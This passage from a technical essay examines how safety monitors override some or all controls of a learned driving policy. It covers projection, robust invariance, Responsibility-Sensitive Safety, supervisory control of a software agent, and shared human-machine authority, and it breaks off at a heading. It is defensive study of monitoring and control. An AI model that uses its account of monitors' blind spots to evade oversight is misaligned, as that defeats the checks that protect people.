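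The division of control was one of several causes. The commission lists twelve factors, including an unclear manual, poor coordination between the pilots and the lack of a direct warning that the stabiliser was far out of position.

### Choosing the linked dimensions together

Joint projection avoids the problem by moving the entire proposed action to the nearest safe one. It could not produce the overtaking crash, because pulling out while braking is not in the safe action set. But the monitor must be able to control the steering as well as the brakes, so the override is usually no longer partial.

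Its other drawback comes from the shape of the safe set. Finding the nearest point of a complicated set can be hard, and Markgraf and colleagues note that designers commonly replace the set with a convex one inside it, which is easier to compute with. For the overtaking car, a convex set that contained both safe manoeuvres would also contain the actions between them, such as braking gently while straddling two lanes. The designer would therefore have to give up either overtaking or dropping back.

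The filter that Eisele and colleagues train has a similar limitation, because its linear condition draws a single flat boundary through the space of actions. In the overtaking table, the safe actions are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the two unsafe ones. To exclude both unsafe actions, such a filter would also have to exclude one of the safe ones.

Projection can also make the policy worse at its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) points out that if training ignored the projection, the corrected policy is generally not optimal, even if the original policy was. Projection also needs a rule for states where no action passes the test. For such states, *FAITH* trains its network to output an action close to the one with the lowest predicted danger.

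An approach that takes less computation is to find out which dimensions affect each other and always override those together. Suppose the safe action set is a product, A(s) = A_G(s) × A_H(s), where G contains steering and acceleration and H contains everything else. The monitor can then take all of G from one safe action and keep all of H from another safe action. The override is still partial, and the combined action is safe.

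However, the groups depend on the state. In gentle driving, a car uses so little of its grip that steering and braking hardly compete for it, but in an emergency swerve they compete for all of it. A group that works in every state may have to include almost every control. On the Airbus, the elevators, the stabiliser and the thrust all affected the nose, so they would have belonged in one group.

Software engineers have met the same problem when combining driver-assistance features. In *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, Bocovich and Atlee (2014) resolve conflicts between features separately for each output of the car. For example, the car could average the requested steering angles. This saves a lot of work, since 24 features needed only six such rules, but it assumes that each output can be set independently of the others.

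A car's speed and steering angle must match for it to turn without skidding, so Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017) changed the design in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*. One option is for a single module to set both. Another is to set the steering first and pass the angle to the module that sets the speed, which then calculates how fast the car can go while keeping its sideways acceleration below 1.176 m/s² (about 0.12 g). The researchers tested the second option in a simulation with 15 features, and the module slowed the car when it entered a bend too fast.

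However, the algorithm skips this calculation in an emergency. If any feature requests emergency braking, the speed module applies the strongest braking requested, whatever the steering angle. This keeps the response simple and quick, but an emergency is also when steering and braking are most likely to compete for grip.

### Checking the combination before carrying it out

The monitor can also test the combined action before releasing it. In the overtaking example, it would test (pull out, brake) instead of only the policy's proposal, and would detect that the combination is unsafe. To do this, the monitor needs the policy's steering command and must predict its effect, taking into account the traffic in the next lane. A monitor with only forward-facing sensors cannot make that prediction, even if it can apply the brakes.

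The test is more useful if the monitor can try several values. With the policy's 0.7 g swerve fixed, it could search for the hardest braking the tyres can supply at the same time, about 0.56 g, and execute that instead of 0.8 g. But in some states, no values the monitor could choose for its own dimensions would make the values kept from the policy safe.

In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) check entire sequences of actions in advance instead of one action at a time. They model a robot, such as a semi-autonomous wheelchair, with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them. They then look for a blended strategy that stays as close as possible to the human's commands and meets a safety requirement with a specified probability. The check therefore covers the combined effect of both controllers'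 commands. This method requires building the model and estimating how the human will behave. They estimated this behavior from data on people using a simulator, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

A check can also reject a good action because the monitor lacks information. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes a robot in a hallway full of people waiting for a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, realises that the crowd is about to clear, and tells the robot to go straight ahead. A safeguard that ignores unsafe commands blocks this command and sends the robot towards the edge of the hallway, where it gets caught among the people entering the lift. This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't measure how often the problem arises.

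### Taking over completely

If the combined action fails the check, the monitor can switch to a whole override and execute its fallback in every dimension. This removes the mismatch because all the values come from one action that the designer has verified as safe.

Before the Nagoya accident, Airbus had developed a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed or pulled hard enough on the control wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. A pilot who took over the elevators would then also stop the autopilot from moving the stabiliser. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reports that Airbus had only recommended the change, and the airline had not yet made it to the aircraft that crashed. After the accident, the French authorities made it mandatory. The US National Transportation Safety Board went further and recommended that the autopilot disconnect at any altitude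 and in any mode.

A whole override also has to come early enough. The first officer did eventually disconnect the autopilots, but by then the stabiliser was almost at its limit, and removing the second controller did not move it back. If a monitor waits until the combined action is clearly failing, its fallback may no longer work. The fallback also has to suit the situation. In the tyre example, full braking in a straight line cannot avoid the obstacle, so the fallback would need its own swerve.

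Giving the monitor complete control is also dangerous if it is wrong. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* discusses emergency systems that disconnect the driver's steering wheel from the road wheels. This prevents a startled driver from steering against the system, but if the system activates by mistake, the driver may be unable to steer away from a crash. A partial override leaves the other controller some ability to correct the monitor's mistakes.

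### Letting the policy choose again

The last remedy keeps the override partial by changing the order of decisions. The monitor fixes its values first and sends them to the policy, which then chooses the kept dimensions again. In the overtaking example, the monitor signals that the car will brake, and a competent policy responds by keeping the car in its lane.

Trautman's alternative to averaging works similarly. The planner tracks several possible routes, and the operator's command makes some more likely than others. If the operator goes left, the planner helps the operator follow a route on the left instead of averaging it with a route on the right.

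Choosing again takes time, because the policy has to run twice within one control step. The policy must also have been trained to use the monitor's values as an input. The monitor still has to check the second choice, because the policy isn't guaranteed to choose well. If the monitor's braking depends on the policy's steering, the two could also keep changing in response to each other without settling. Zibaeenejad and colleagues therefore require information to pass between modules in one direction only. Where this is impossible, they either set both values in one module or let one module use an out-of-date value from the other.

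Having the policy choose again cannot help if the monitor's values leave no safe option. In the tyre example, once the monitor has fixed the braking at 0.8 g, no steering command can move the car 2 metres sideways within 20 metres. The monitor would have to reduce the braking before asking the policy to choose again.

A monitor that controls only the brakes has two options. It can check the combined action and adjust its braking to fit the policy's steering, or it can request different steering from the policy. It can't use joint projection, grouping or a whole override, because these all require control of the steering. If no amount of braking makes the current steering safe, the monitor depends on the policy to change it.

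## When control over some dimensions is enough for safety

A monitor that controls only the brakes has to act before the car reaches a state where no amount of braking can make up for the policy's steering. The monitor usually cannot predict the steering, but it cannot ignore it, because steering and braking affect each other. It can instead account for every steering command the policy could give. If braking can keep the car safe in all of those cases, the safety guarantee holds for any policy, even a badly trained one.

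### The kept dimensions as a disturbance

The executed action is (b, d), where b stands for the values set by the monitor and d for the policy's values that are left unchanged. D is the set of all values that d can take, and f(s, b, d) is the state that follows. Control engineers would call d a disturbance, meaning an input, such as a gust of wind, that affects the machine but that the controller does not choose.

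A set R of states is robustly invariant if every state in R satisfies the constraints and

for every s in R there is a b such that f(s, b, d) ∈ R for every d in D.

*Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Anevlavis and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition for disturbances that the controller cannot measure. It is stricter than the definition of the safe set S, which required only one good action and let that action combine steering and braking. In R, the monitor's values have to work whatever the policy does with the other dimensions. The car travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres from an obstacle, was in S because it could still swerve. If the monitor controls only the brakes, no robustly invariant set contains that state, because the policy might drive straight on. The state also has to include anything the kept dimensions can change,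 such as whether a gripper is holding a load.

Engineers can find the largest such set by elimination. They start with all the states that satisfy the constraints and remove those from which the monitor cannot guarantee staying in the set for one more step. Because the set is now smaller, they repeat the test on what is left. For linear systems, *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) describes the states left after k rounds as those that the controller can keep within the constraints for at least k steps. Any states that remain after every round form the largest robustly invariant set. Liu and colleagues note that the procedure may never finish and works poorly with many state variables, so engineers often compute a smaller set instead.

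Control of the brakes can be enough when all obstacles are stationary, because steering has no effect on a stopped car. Under full braking, the car doing 20 m/s stops within 25 metres however the policy steers, so full braking is safe if there is nothing within that distance.

This assumes that steering does not reduce the grip available for braking. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a car in a tight turn has trouble braking. Suppose the tyres can again supply 0.9 g in total, but only the grip not used for steering is available for braking. If the policy turns at 0.5 g throughout, the stopping distance rises from 25 to about 27 metres. At 0.85 g it rises to about 69 metres.

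### Who chooses first

Suppose the monitor sets b and the policy sets d, both between −1 and 1, and the machine is safe as long as the two values are within 0.5 of each other. A monitor that reads d before acting can always keep the machine safe by setting b = d. But if the monitor has to commit first, no value of b guarantees safety, because the safe values of d span an interval of length at most 1, while the policy can choose from an interval of length 2. For example, if b = 0, the policy can make the machine unsafe by setting d = 1.

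The definition of R assumes that the monitor commits first, since a single b has to work for every d. If the monitor can read d, the condition becomes easier to meet:

for every s in R and every d in D there is a b such that f(s, b, d) ∈ R.

Liu and colleagues observe that the two conditions differ only in the order of "for every d" and "there is a b". A set that meets the first condition always meets the second, but the reverse isn't true.

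In an ordinary control step, the policy proposes its action before the monitor acts, so the monitor can choose its own action in response. It can't do this if it doesn't receive the steering command. A monitor that receives the command one step late keeps part of the advantage. In the example, if the policy can change d by at most 0.5 per step, the monitor can safely copy the previous value of d.

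If the policy can choose again after the monitor sets its values, the policy chooses last, so without a further check, those values must be safe for every choice the policy could make. For machines that change continuously, *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) makes the more cautious assumption that the controller picks its command without access to the current disturbance, which can react to that command.

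### How strong the monitor's controls must be

Reading the policy's command does not help if the monitor's controls are too weak. Suppose the clearance between a robot and a wall changes at a rate of b + d metres per second. The monitor can set b between −1 and 1, and the policy can set d between −k and k. Near the wall, the monitor's best choice is b = 1 whatever the policy does, so knowing d first doesn't change its choice. If the policy sets d = −k, the clearance changes at a rate of 1 − k, so the monitor can keep the robot from moving into the wall only if k is at most 1.

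With k = 1.5, the policy can push the robot towards the wall at 0.5 m/s even when the monitor pushes back as hard as it can. Starting further away only delays the collision. From 10 metres away, the robot would take 20 seconds to reach the wall, so the monitor could still guarantee safety for a task that takes less time than that. The elimination procedure gives the same result. With one-second steps, the first round removes all clearances below 0.5 metres, the second removes those below 1 metre, and later rounds eventually remove every other clearance.

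Who chooses first matters again if the robot has to stay between two walls. With k = 0.5 and steps of one second, a monitor that reads d before choosing can cancel it exactly and keep the robot in place, however little room there is. A monitor that has to choose first needs at least 1 metre of free space between the walls, because the policy could then push either way.

The number of dimensions a monitor controls is therefore a poor guide to whether it can guarantee safety. For example, a monitor that controls one strong brake may be able to guarantee safety in a situation where a monitor that controls several weak motors cannot.

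### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, worked out this kind of worst-case reasoning in detail for road traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that specify when and how a car must respond to another. The unknown inputs are the other driver's actions and whatever the car does before its response begins.

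The rule for following another car uses the worst case described earlier, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates for its whole response time. The minimum safe gap is

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2q_r) − v_f² / (2q_f)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a_max is its maximum acceleration. After its response time, the rear car brakes at q_r or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than q_f. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

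*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a_max = 2 m/s², q_r = 4 m/s² and q_f = 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the rear car covers 7.6 metres before it brakes and 81.9 metres while braking, and the front car covers 39.1 metres, so the safe gap is about 50.4 metres. A monitor that controls only the brakes can enforce this rule on a single-lane road.

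RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. In the worst case, the two cars accelerate sideways towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways, which means steering to stop the drift. The distance is safe if a small margin remains between them at the end. If neither car is drifting at first, the response time is half a second, and sideways acceleration and braking are both 1 m/s², the minimum safe distance is half a metre plus the margin.

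Two cars can collide only if they overlap both along the road and across it, so a safe distance in either direction is enough to keep them apart. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last.

| Situation | Distance that was already unsafe | Distance that became unsafe last | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
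| One car closes in on another in its lane | Sideways | Along the road | The rear car brakes |
| A car drifts towards another alongside it | Along the road | Sideways | The cars stop moving towards each other |
| Two cars approach head-on in one lane | Sideways | Along the road | Both cars brake |

This rule exists because the distance that became unsafe last was safe until that moment, so there is still just enough room to stop in that direction. The other distance may have been unsafe for a long time. Two cars driving side by side have no gap along the road, and braking might not open one in time, but they still have room to stop drifting toward each other.

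Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this fact to prove that no two cars collide if all cars follow the rules. Two cars cannot collide while the situation is not dangerous. When it becomes dangerous, there is still enough room for the required response to prevent a collision, and the response continues until the danger has passed or the cars have stopped approaching each other in that direction. The same argument applies each time the situation becomes dangerous again.

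Each response in the table restricts either speed or sideways movement and leaves the other free, so a monitor that enforces RSS often needs only a partial override. But it must be able to control both. Suppose the car is following a lorry, and the policy steers towards another car alongside. The sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the monitor has to stop the sideways drift, which it can't do if it controls only the brakes.

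### Responding to several cars at once

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car in traffic can consider the other cars one at a time. In a single lane, each car ahead sets an upper limit on acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate when another approached quickly from behind, it might have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the one ahead. The calculation would then have to consider all the cars together, which would take much more computation and need a different proof.

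Roads that meet at an angle make this harder. Where two routes overlap, a car might have to follow one route to stay clear of one vehicle and the other route to stay clear of another. The general version of the rules avoids this conflict by expressing every response as braking along or across the car's own route. The car can then brake along its route for one vehicle and stop drifting sideways for the other.

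The tyres must still have enough grip to do both at once. Braking at 4 m/s² while braking sideways at 1 m/s² takes about 4.1 m/s² of grip, which a dry road easily supplies. If a slippery road supplies only 4 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² uses all of it, so the car cannot satisfy both rules even though they don't contradict each other. *VLM-CASE* (2026) notes that safety models of this kind typically treat the two directions independently.

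### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on assumptions about both cars. The front car must not brake harder than q_f or roll backwards. The rear car must respond within ρ, accelerate no faster than a_max in the meantime, and then brake at q_r or harder. Koopman and colleagues list everyday ways these assumptions can fail, such as worn brakes, ice, and a car ahead that swerves away to reveal a much slower one. The sensors must also measure speeds and distances correctly.

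The formula also assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is required to. Hasuo describes this assumption as crucial to the proof, and Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail without it. Suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second of accelerating at 2 m/s², and the front car can only brake at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point. But the rear car gains almost 1.9 metres before it slows to the front car's speed, so with no gap it would hit the front car. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases.

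Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for machines that combine software with physical motion, to prove that the rule for cars in one lane prevents collisions for any accelerations it permits. They explicitly assume, among other starting conditions, that the cars begin a safe distance apart and that the front car can brake harder than the rear car has to. The proof covers only movement along the lane.

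The proof for several lanes also assumes that every other road user follows the rules. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and used reinforcement learning to search for collisions. In one collision, the pedestrian walked into the front corner of the car, which had braked hard and complied with RSS at every step. Like the "legal" safety described earlier, RSS is designed to ensure only that a car does not cause an accident.

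### Forbidding events instead of setting values

In many systems the important actions are separate events, such as opening a valve or sending a message. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory for such systems. The supervisor, which corresponds to the monitor, observes the events so far and can forbid controllable events from happening next. The other events, called uncontrollable, may happen whenever the system allows them. Any policy action that the monitor cannot block is an uncontrollable event.

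A specification K lists the permitted sequences of events. It is controllable if, for every sequence s that can occur on the way to completing a permitted one, and every uncontrollable event e,

if e can happen after s, then s followed by e is also permitted.

The supervisor must never need to block an event that it cannot block. Reniers and Cai (2024) give this condition in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* and explain that every specification has a largest controllable part, so there is a least restrictive way to enforce it.

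For example, suppose a monitor can stop a software agent from opening a customer file but cannot stop it from sending messages. The specification says that the agent must not send a message after opening the file. This specification is not controllable, because the monitor cannot block a message once the file is open. The monitor therefore has to forbid opening the file. If the agent can permanently disconnect from the network, the monitor can allow it to open the file after disconnecting, because the agent can no longer send anything.

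The monitor also needs enough information. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) states the standard result that a supervisor that observes only some events can exactly enforce a specification if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable. Observability means roughly that the supervisor never has to act differently after two histories it cannot tell apart. If the monitor in the example cannot tell whether the agent has disconnected, it can never safely allow the file to be opened.

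Most monitors in cars can do more than forbid events. An emergency brake, for example, actively slows the car down. Reniers and Cai extend the theory to events that the supervisor can force before anything else happens. One of their examples is landing a plane, which a controller can force within, say, 15 minutes but cannot prevent forever. If the monitor in the software example could disconnect the agent after it opened the file but before it could send anything, the monitor could allow the file to be opened at any time. Reniers and Cai prove that a supervisor that can force events can enforce a specification under a weaker condition than before. Whenever an uncontrollable event would break the specification, the supervisor must be able to force a permitted event first.

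### Limits on what the policy may do

The main objection to worst-case guarantees is that they are too cautious to be useful. Suppose a car is driving level with another, 1 metre to its side, and the monitor controls only the brakes. If the policy swerves towards the other car at 3 m/s², it covers the metre in about 0.8 seconds. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a response time of 0.3 seconds, it falls back only about 1 metre before the two touch. To rule out this collision, the monitor could never let the car drive this close alongside another, even if the policy would never swerve like that.

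Worst-case assumptions about other drivers have the same effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the front car could brake infinitely hard, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking conditions. The gaps ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car could brake much harder than the front one, to 727 metres, when the rear car was on ice and the front one had excellent grip. A single rule for all conditions would have to require the longest gap.

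The usual solution is to assume limits on the unknown inputs. If the policy can accelerate sideways at no more than 1 m/s², the car takes about 1.4 seconds to cross the metre. In that time the monitor can make it fall back by about 5 metres, enough to clear a car 4.5 metres long if the road behind is empty. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows that a robustly invariant set stays robustly invariant if the disturbance's range shrinks or the controller's range grows. A guarantee that allows for sideways acceleration of up to 1 m/s² therefore also covers any policy with a lower limit.

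In *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016), Xu, Grizzle and colleagues apply such limits in both directions. Lane keeping controls the steering and cruise control sets the speed, and each affects the other through the car's motion. The lane-keeping controller assumes that the speed stays within a fixed range, which the cruise control guarantees. The cruise control assumes a limit on how much the car's turning and sideways motion affect its speed, which the lane keeping guarantees. Engineers can then design each controller separately, and the car satisfies both sets of safety constraints when the two run together. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this in a vehicle simulator.

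In that design, both controllers are proven to stay within their limits. A learned policy has no such proof, so something else has to enforce the limit, such as a device that caps the steering command. The monitor's side then has some control over the steering, although a fixed cap is much simpler than a controller that can steer. The cap can also prevent a manoeuvre that would have saved the car. In the tyre example, the swerve that avoided the obstacle needed 0.7 g, or almost 7 m/s², so a limit of 1 m/s² would have ruled it out.

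The limits can instead vary with the conditions. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry, flat roads or icy hills, and proving safety separately for each. This allows short gaps on dry roads and long ones on ice, but the guarantee fails if the car misidentifies which region it is in. *VLM-CASE* uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to adapt the safety limits to the surroundings, so the guarantee depends partly on how accurately a learned model assesses the road.

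A designer can also plan for cases where an assumption fails. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) use two RSS rules as successive fallbacks for a car with an unverified main controller, and prove what each layer guarantees. The first rule brings the car to a planned stopping place at the roadside but assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed. If they don't, a second rule takes over, which makes weaker assumptions but only avoids collisions. If a policy exceeded its steering limit, a similar second layer would have to take over the steering, which a monitor that controls only the brakes cannot do.

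## Who has the last word on each control

When a monitor is connected to the steering as well as the brakes, the designer also has to decide which command prevails if the monitor steers left and the policy steers right. Researchers have studied this question mostly in machines that a person and a computer operate together, where the person usually has the last word.

### Control, authority, ability and responsibility

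In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate control to authority, ability and responsibility. Whoever is moving an actuator, such as the steering motor, has control of it. Authority is the right to decide when two controllers disagree, and a controller can have it without using it. Ability means having what the job requires, including sensors, skill and enough time. Responsibility is the duty to do the job properly and to answer for the result.

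Suppose a lane-keeping system is steering a car on a motorway while the driver reads a message. The system misreads a lane marking, and the car drifts at 1 m/s towards a lorry 0.8 metres away. The system has control of the steering, but the driver has authority over it because turning the wheel would override the system. The driver needs about two seconds to look up and react, but the car hits the lorry after 0.8 seconds, so the driver lacks the ability to prevent the crash. The driver is still responsible for it under the rules for such systems.

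To avoid this kind of mismatch, designers try not to give anyone more authority than ability, or more responsibility than they have authority or ability to meet. In the car with the monitored brake, the monitor always has authority over the acceleration, even though the policy controls it at almost every step. The policy has authority over the steering only because nothing in the car can overrule it. The people who build and operate the car are responsible for both programs. A company that held the monitor's designers responsible for a crash caused by the policy's steering would be giving them responsibility without authority.

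The monitor also has the authority to change who controls what, since it determines when an override begins and ends, and the policy can't block this.

### Switching, sharing a wheel and weighing confidence

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is switching, where one controller has full control of a dimension until the other takes over. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, observe that this is the easiest arrangement for engineers to build but may not be the most natural one for people. In a difficult situation, the automation often only alerts the operator that they are back in full control.

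They recommend haptic shared control instead, in which the driver and a motor both push on the same steering wheel and each senses the other's force. The wheel's position steers the car. The motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the automation's recommended angle, so the driver feels a stronger pull the further the wheel is from that angle.

The driver's arms also behave somewhat like a spring. If the motor pulls towards angle x_m with stiffness K, and the driver pulls towards x_d with stiffness k, the wheel settles where the forces balance:

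x = (K x_m + k x_d) / (K + k).

Suppose the motor pulls towards 10° left and the driver wants to go straight. If both are equally stiff, the wheel settles at 5° left. If the driver's arms become nine times as stiff as the motor, the wheel settles at 1° left. This is the same as blending with λ = K/(K + k), except that the driver can change λ at any moment by tensing or relaxing. A driver who notices that the average leads into an obstacle can push harder.

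Abbink and colleagues call the steering motor's stiffness the level of haptic authority. The driver always has the last word as long as the motor can't push harder than a person can. With a stiff enough motor, the steering becomes automatic. Stiffening an accelerator pedal, however, only makes it harder to press. A pedal too stiff to press prevents the driver from accelerating but doesn't give the automation control of the speed.

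Abbink and colleagues report that an early steering system of this kind improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to watch the road by about 29%. But when objects in the lane forced drivers to change lanes, they worked harder and hit more objects than without the system, because the motor kept pulling them back. A later design made the wheel easier to turn away from an obstacle and let the driver choose which side to steer toward. In a simulator, drivers using it had fewer crashes than unassisted drivers and reacted at least a tenth of a second sooner. Most of these experiments compared haptic shared control with unassisted driving rather than with full automation, and few looked at long-term use.

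A third approach is arbitration, in which a rule sets the weight of each controller's command. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, studied which rules people prefer in an assistive robot. They concluded that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

For a robot arm that guesses which object the user is reaching for, a simple measure of confidence is

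c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the guessed object and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is 40 cm and the arm is 10 cm from a cup, c is 0.75. A timid robot gives more help as c rises, but only up to a limit, so the user always keeps some control. An aggressive robot takes over once c passes a threshold, which amounts to switching.

Confidence can also depend on who has better information. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) describes a wheelchair user crossing a room where a robot vacuum cleaner is moving around. The wheelchair's software has information about how the cleaner moves that the user lacks. Where a collision is likely, the user's choices might get a weight of only 0.1. The weights apply to the probability of each action, so the wheelchair carries out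 one whole action instead of averaging two. Neither controller has the last word unless its weight is 1, so at a weight of 0.1, a dangerous move that only the user wants still has a one-in-ten chance of happening.

### What carries over to a neural policy

Switching works as well with a neural policy as with a person, because the monitor doesn't need the policy's cooperation. A partial override is switching applied separately to each dimension.

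Haptic shared control doesn't carry over directly to a learned policy, which can't feel the wheel resist. If the policy commands 10° and a motor holds the wheel at 5°, the policy can detect the difference only if it receives the wheel's measured angle as an input. Even then, it would respond sensibly only if it had been trained to handle the difference. A designer could imitate a driver's stiffening arms by having the policy output a stiffness along with each angle. The designer would then have to cap the stiffness, or the policy could outweigh the monitor whenever it was confident in a wrong angle.

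Arbitration carries over more easily because it only needs numbers. Each dimension can have its own weight:

uᵢ = (1 − λᵢ)aᵢ + λᵢbᵢ.

In a partial override, the weight λᵢ on each control is either 0 or 1, with at least one of each. Confidence is hard to measure. A policy can assign a high probability to a bad action, so its own confidence is poor evidence of its ability. The monitor's ability is sometimes easier to judge. For example, if the monitor has no view of the next lane, it should have little or no weight in decisions to steer there.

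### When overruling the car switches it off

Two cars can give the driver the same authority over the steering, but one can make it harder to use than the other. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars that can steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road-safety organisation, funded the study.

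The owners drove cars from Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan/Infiniti, with about 315 people in each group. They answered online between August 2023 and March 2024, after a screening test in which they had to find information on a picture of their system's display. They then watched three videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car from the same maker as their own. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

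In a cooperative system, lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how each system responded at the time of the study. The last two columns show how many owners said they would have no hands on the wheel.

| System | When the driver steers within the lane | Hands-free driving allowed | No hands, clear road | No hands, swerving trailer |
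|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Lane centring stays on | On some roads | 11% | 7% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Lane centring stays on | No | 4% | 3% |
| GM Super Cruise | Stops, and can resume after the driver re-centres the car and stops steering | On some roads | 9% | 11% |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stops until the driver reactivates it | No | 7% | 9% |

Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to expect to drive hands-free when passing the steady trailer, and 48% less likely when passing the swerving one. These figures take into account how often each owner usually drove hands-free. They are fairly imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 9% to 61% and 22% to 67%. On the clear road, the two groups were almost equally likely to expect to drive hands-free. In all three situations, owners of cooperative systems were also 26% to 36% more likely to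 say they would steer to one side of the lane.

The percentages sound large partly because few owners in any group said they would have kept their hands off the wheel. For the swerving trailer, it was roughly one owner in ten compared with one in twenty. But the pattern is consistent. Ford owners gave this answer less often than GM owners, whose system also allows hands-free driving, and Nissan owners gave it less often than Tesla owners, whose system also requires hands on the wheel.

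Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may be reluctant to intervene if they have to keep reactivating the system. The survey can't establish this, especially since most owners in every group believed that their own system stayed on. Drivers who like to steer may also choose cars from different makers. And respondents watched a video and said what they expected to do, so the survey shows that system design and willingness to intervene are correlated, but not that cooperative steering makes drivers react faster or crash less. Testing that would require observing people on the road or in a simulator, ideally with randomly assigned systems.

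Mueller and colleagues explain that in all four systems, pressing the accelerator overrides the automation only until the driver releases it. Pressing the brake, however, switches off all the support, so a driver who only wants to slow down also has to take over the steering.

### A filter that makes small corrections

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing simulator experiment in which the researchers assigned systems to drivers. A person took the policy's place, and the monitor could change the steering, throttle and brake.

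Their monitor uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the smallest distance from the track's edge or another car that would occur if the car carried out action a now and then drove as safely as possible. V(s) is the value of Q for the best available action. The monitor executes the action u nearest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(s, u) ≥ γV(s), with γ = 0.7.

For example, if the best action would keep the car at least 2 metres clear, the monitor accepts any action that keeps it at least 1.4 metres clear. This is a step-by-step version of the control barrier function condition. It lets the margin shrink only gradually, so corrections start early and are usually small.

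To find u, the program tests 2,000 actions on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback's, and selects the one closest to the driver's that satisfies the condition. In effect, it blends the two actions using the smallest λ that works. All three controls can change at once, so this is usually a whole override, even when the correction is small. The researchers first tried searching the full range of actions, but this was less safe because the network's estimates contain errors. The researchers don't prove that the learned filter is safe.

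They compared the smooth filter with a last-resort filter that used the same network but did nothing until V(s) reached zero, and then replaced the driver's action with the fallback. Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the smooth filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then another five without help. Before the middle session, all of them were told only that an AI might assist them.

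The smooth filter kept failures close to zero, and its drivers left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The difference in collisions was not statistically significant, and neither were the safety differences between the two filters. Oh and colleagues did not train the network against opponents that deliberately cause crashes, because that would have made overtaking impossible.

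The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. But it changed the driver's input less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1. Drivers with the smooth filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the last-resort filter. Unassisted drivers gave the highest ratings, but the difference from the smooth-filter group was not statistically significant. The smooth filter may still have affected drivers' sense of control, since a modest difference could go undetected in groups of 25 to 29 people.

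Frequent small corrections can therefore feel less intrusive than rare large ones. However, the two filters differed in when they intervened and in how closely they followed the driver's input, so the experiment can't separate these effects. Drivers also saw on-screen arrows showing how the filter was changing the steering and the pedals.

Both filters had final authority over every control, yet drivers felt more in charge with one than with the other. A person's sense of control therefore does not reliably show who has authority. A neural policy has no sense of control to preserve, so smooth corrections need another justification, such as a more comfortable ride for the passengers.

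### What UN Regulation 171 requires

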